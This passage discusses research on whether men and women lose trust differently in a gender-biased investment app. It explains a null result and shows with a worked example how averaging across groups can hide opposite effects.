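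Draws and colleagues expected a similar difference but did not find one. As the gap grew, women expected to benefit less from the app and men's expected benefit stayed the same, but men and women did not differ significantly in how much trust they lost (p = 0.096). The data supported a model with equal effects about 3.6 times as strongly as one with different effects, which is only modest evidence for equal effects. If the effects are equal, men lost trust in an app they still expected to make them money, so self-interest cannot explain their reaction.

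The two studies may disagree because they asked participants for different things. A man can doubt that an app gives women correct advice and still invest his own money where men earn the most. Perceived bias then lowers his stated trust in the model but not his use of it. If some men instead trust a model more once they learn that it favours them, averages across men and women will be misleading. For example, if a clear chart raises perceived bias equally for everyone but lowers women's trust by eight points and raises men's by four, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would show a two-point drop. That is a quarter of the drop among women and in the opposite direction from the change among men.
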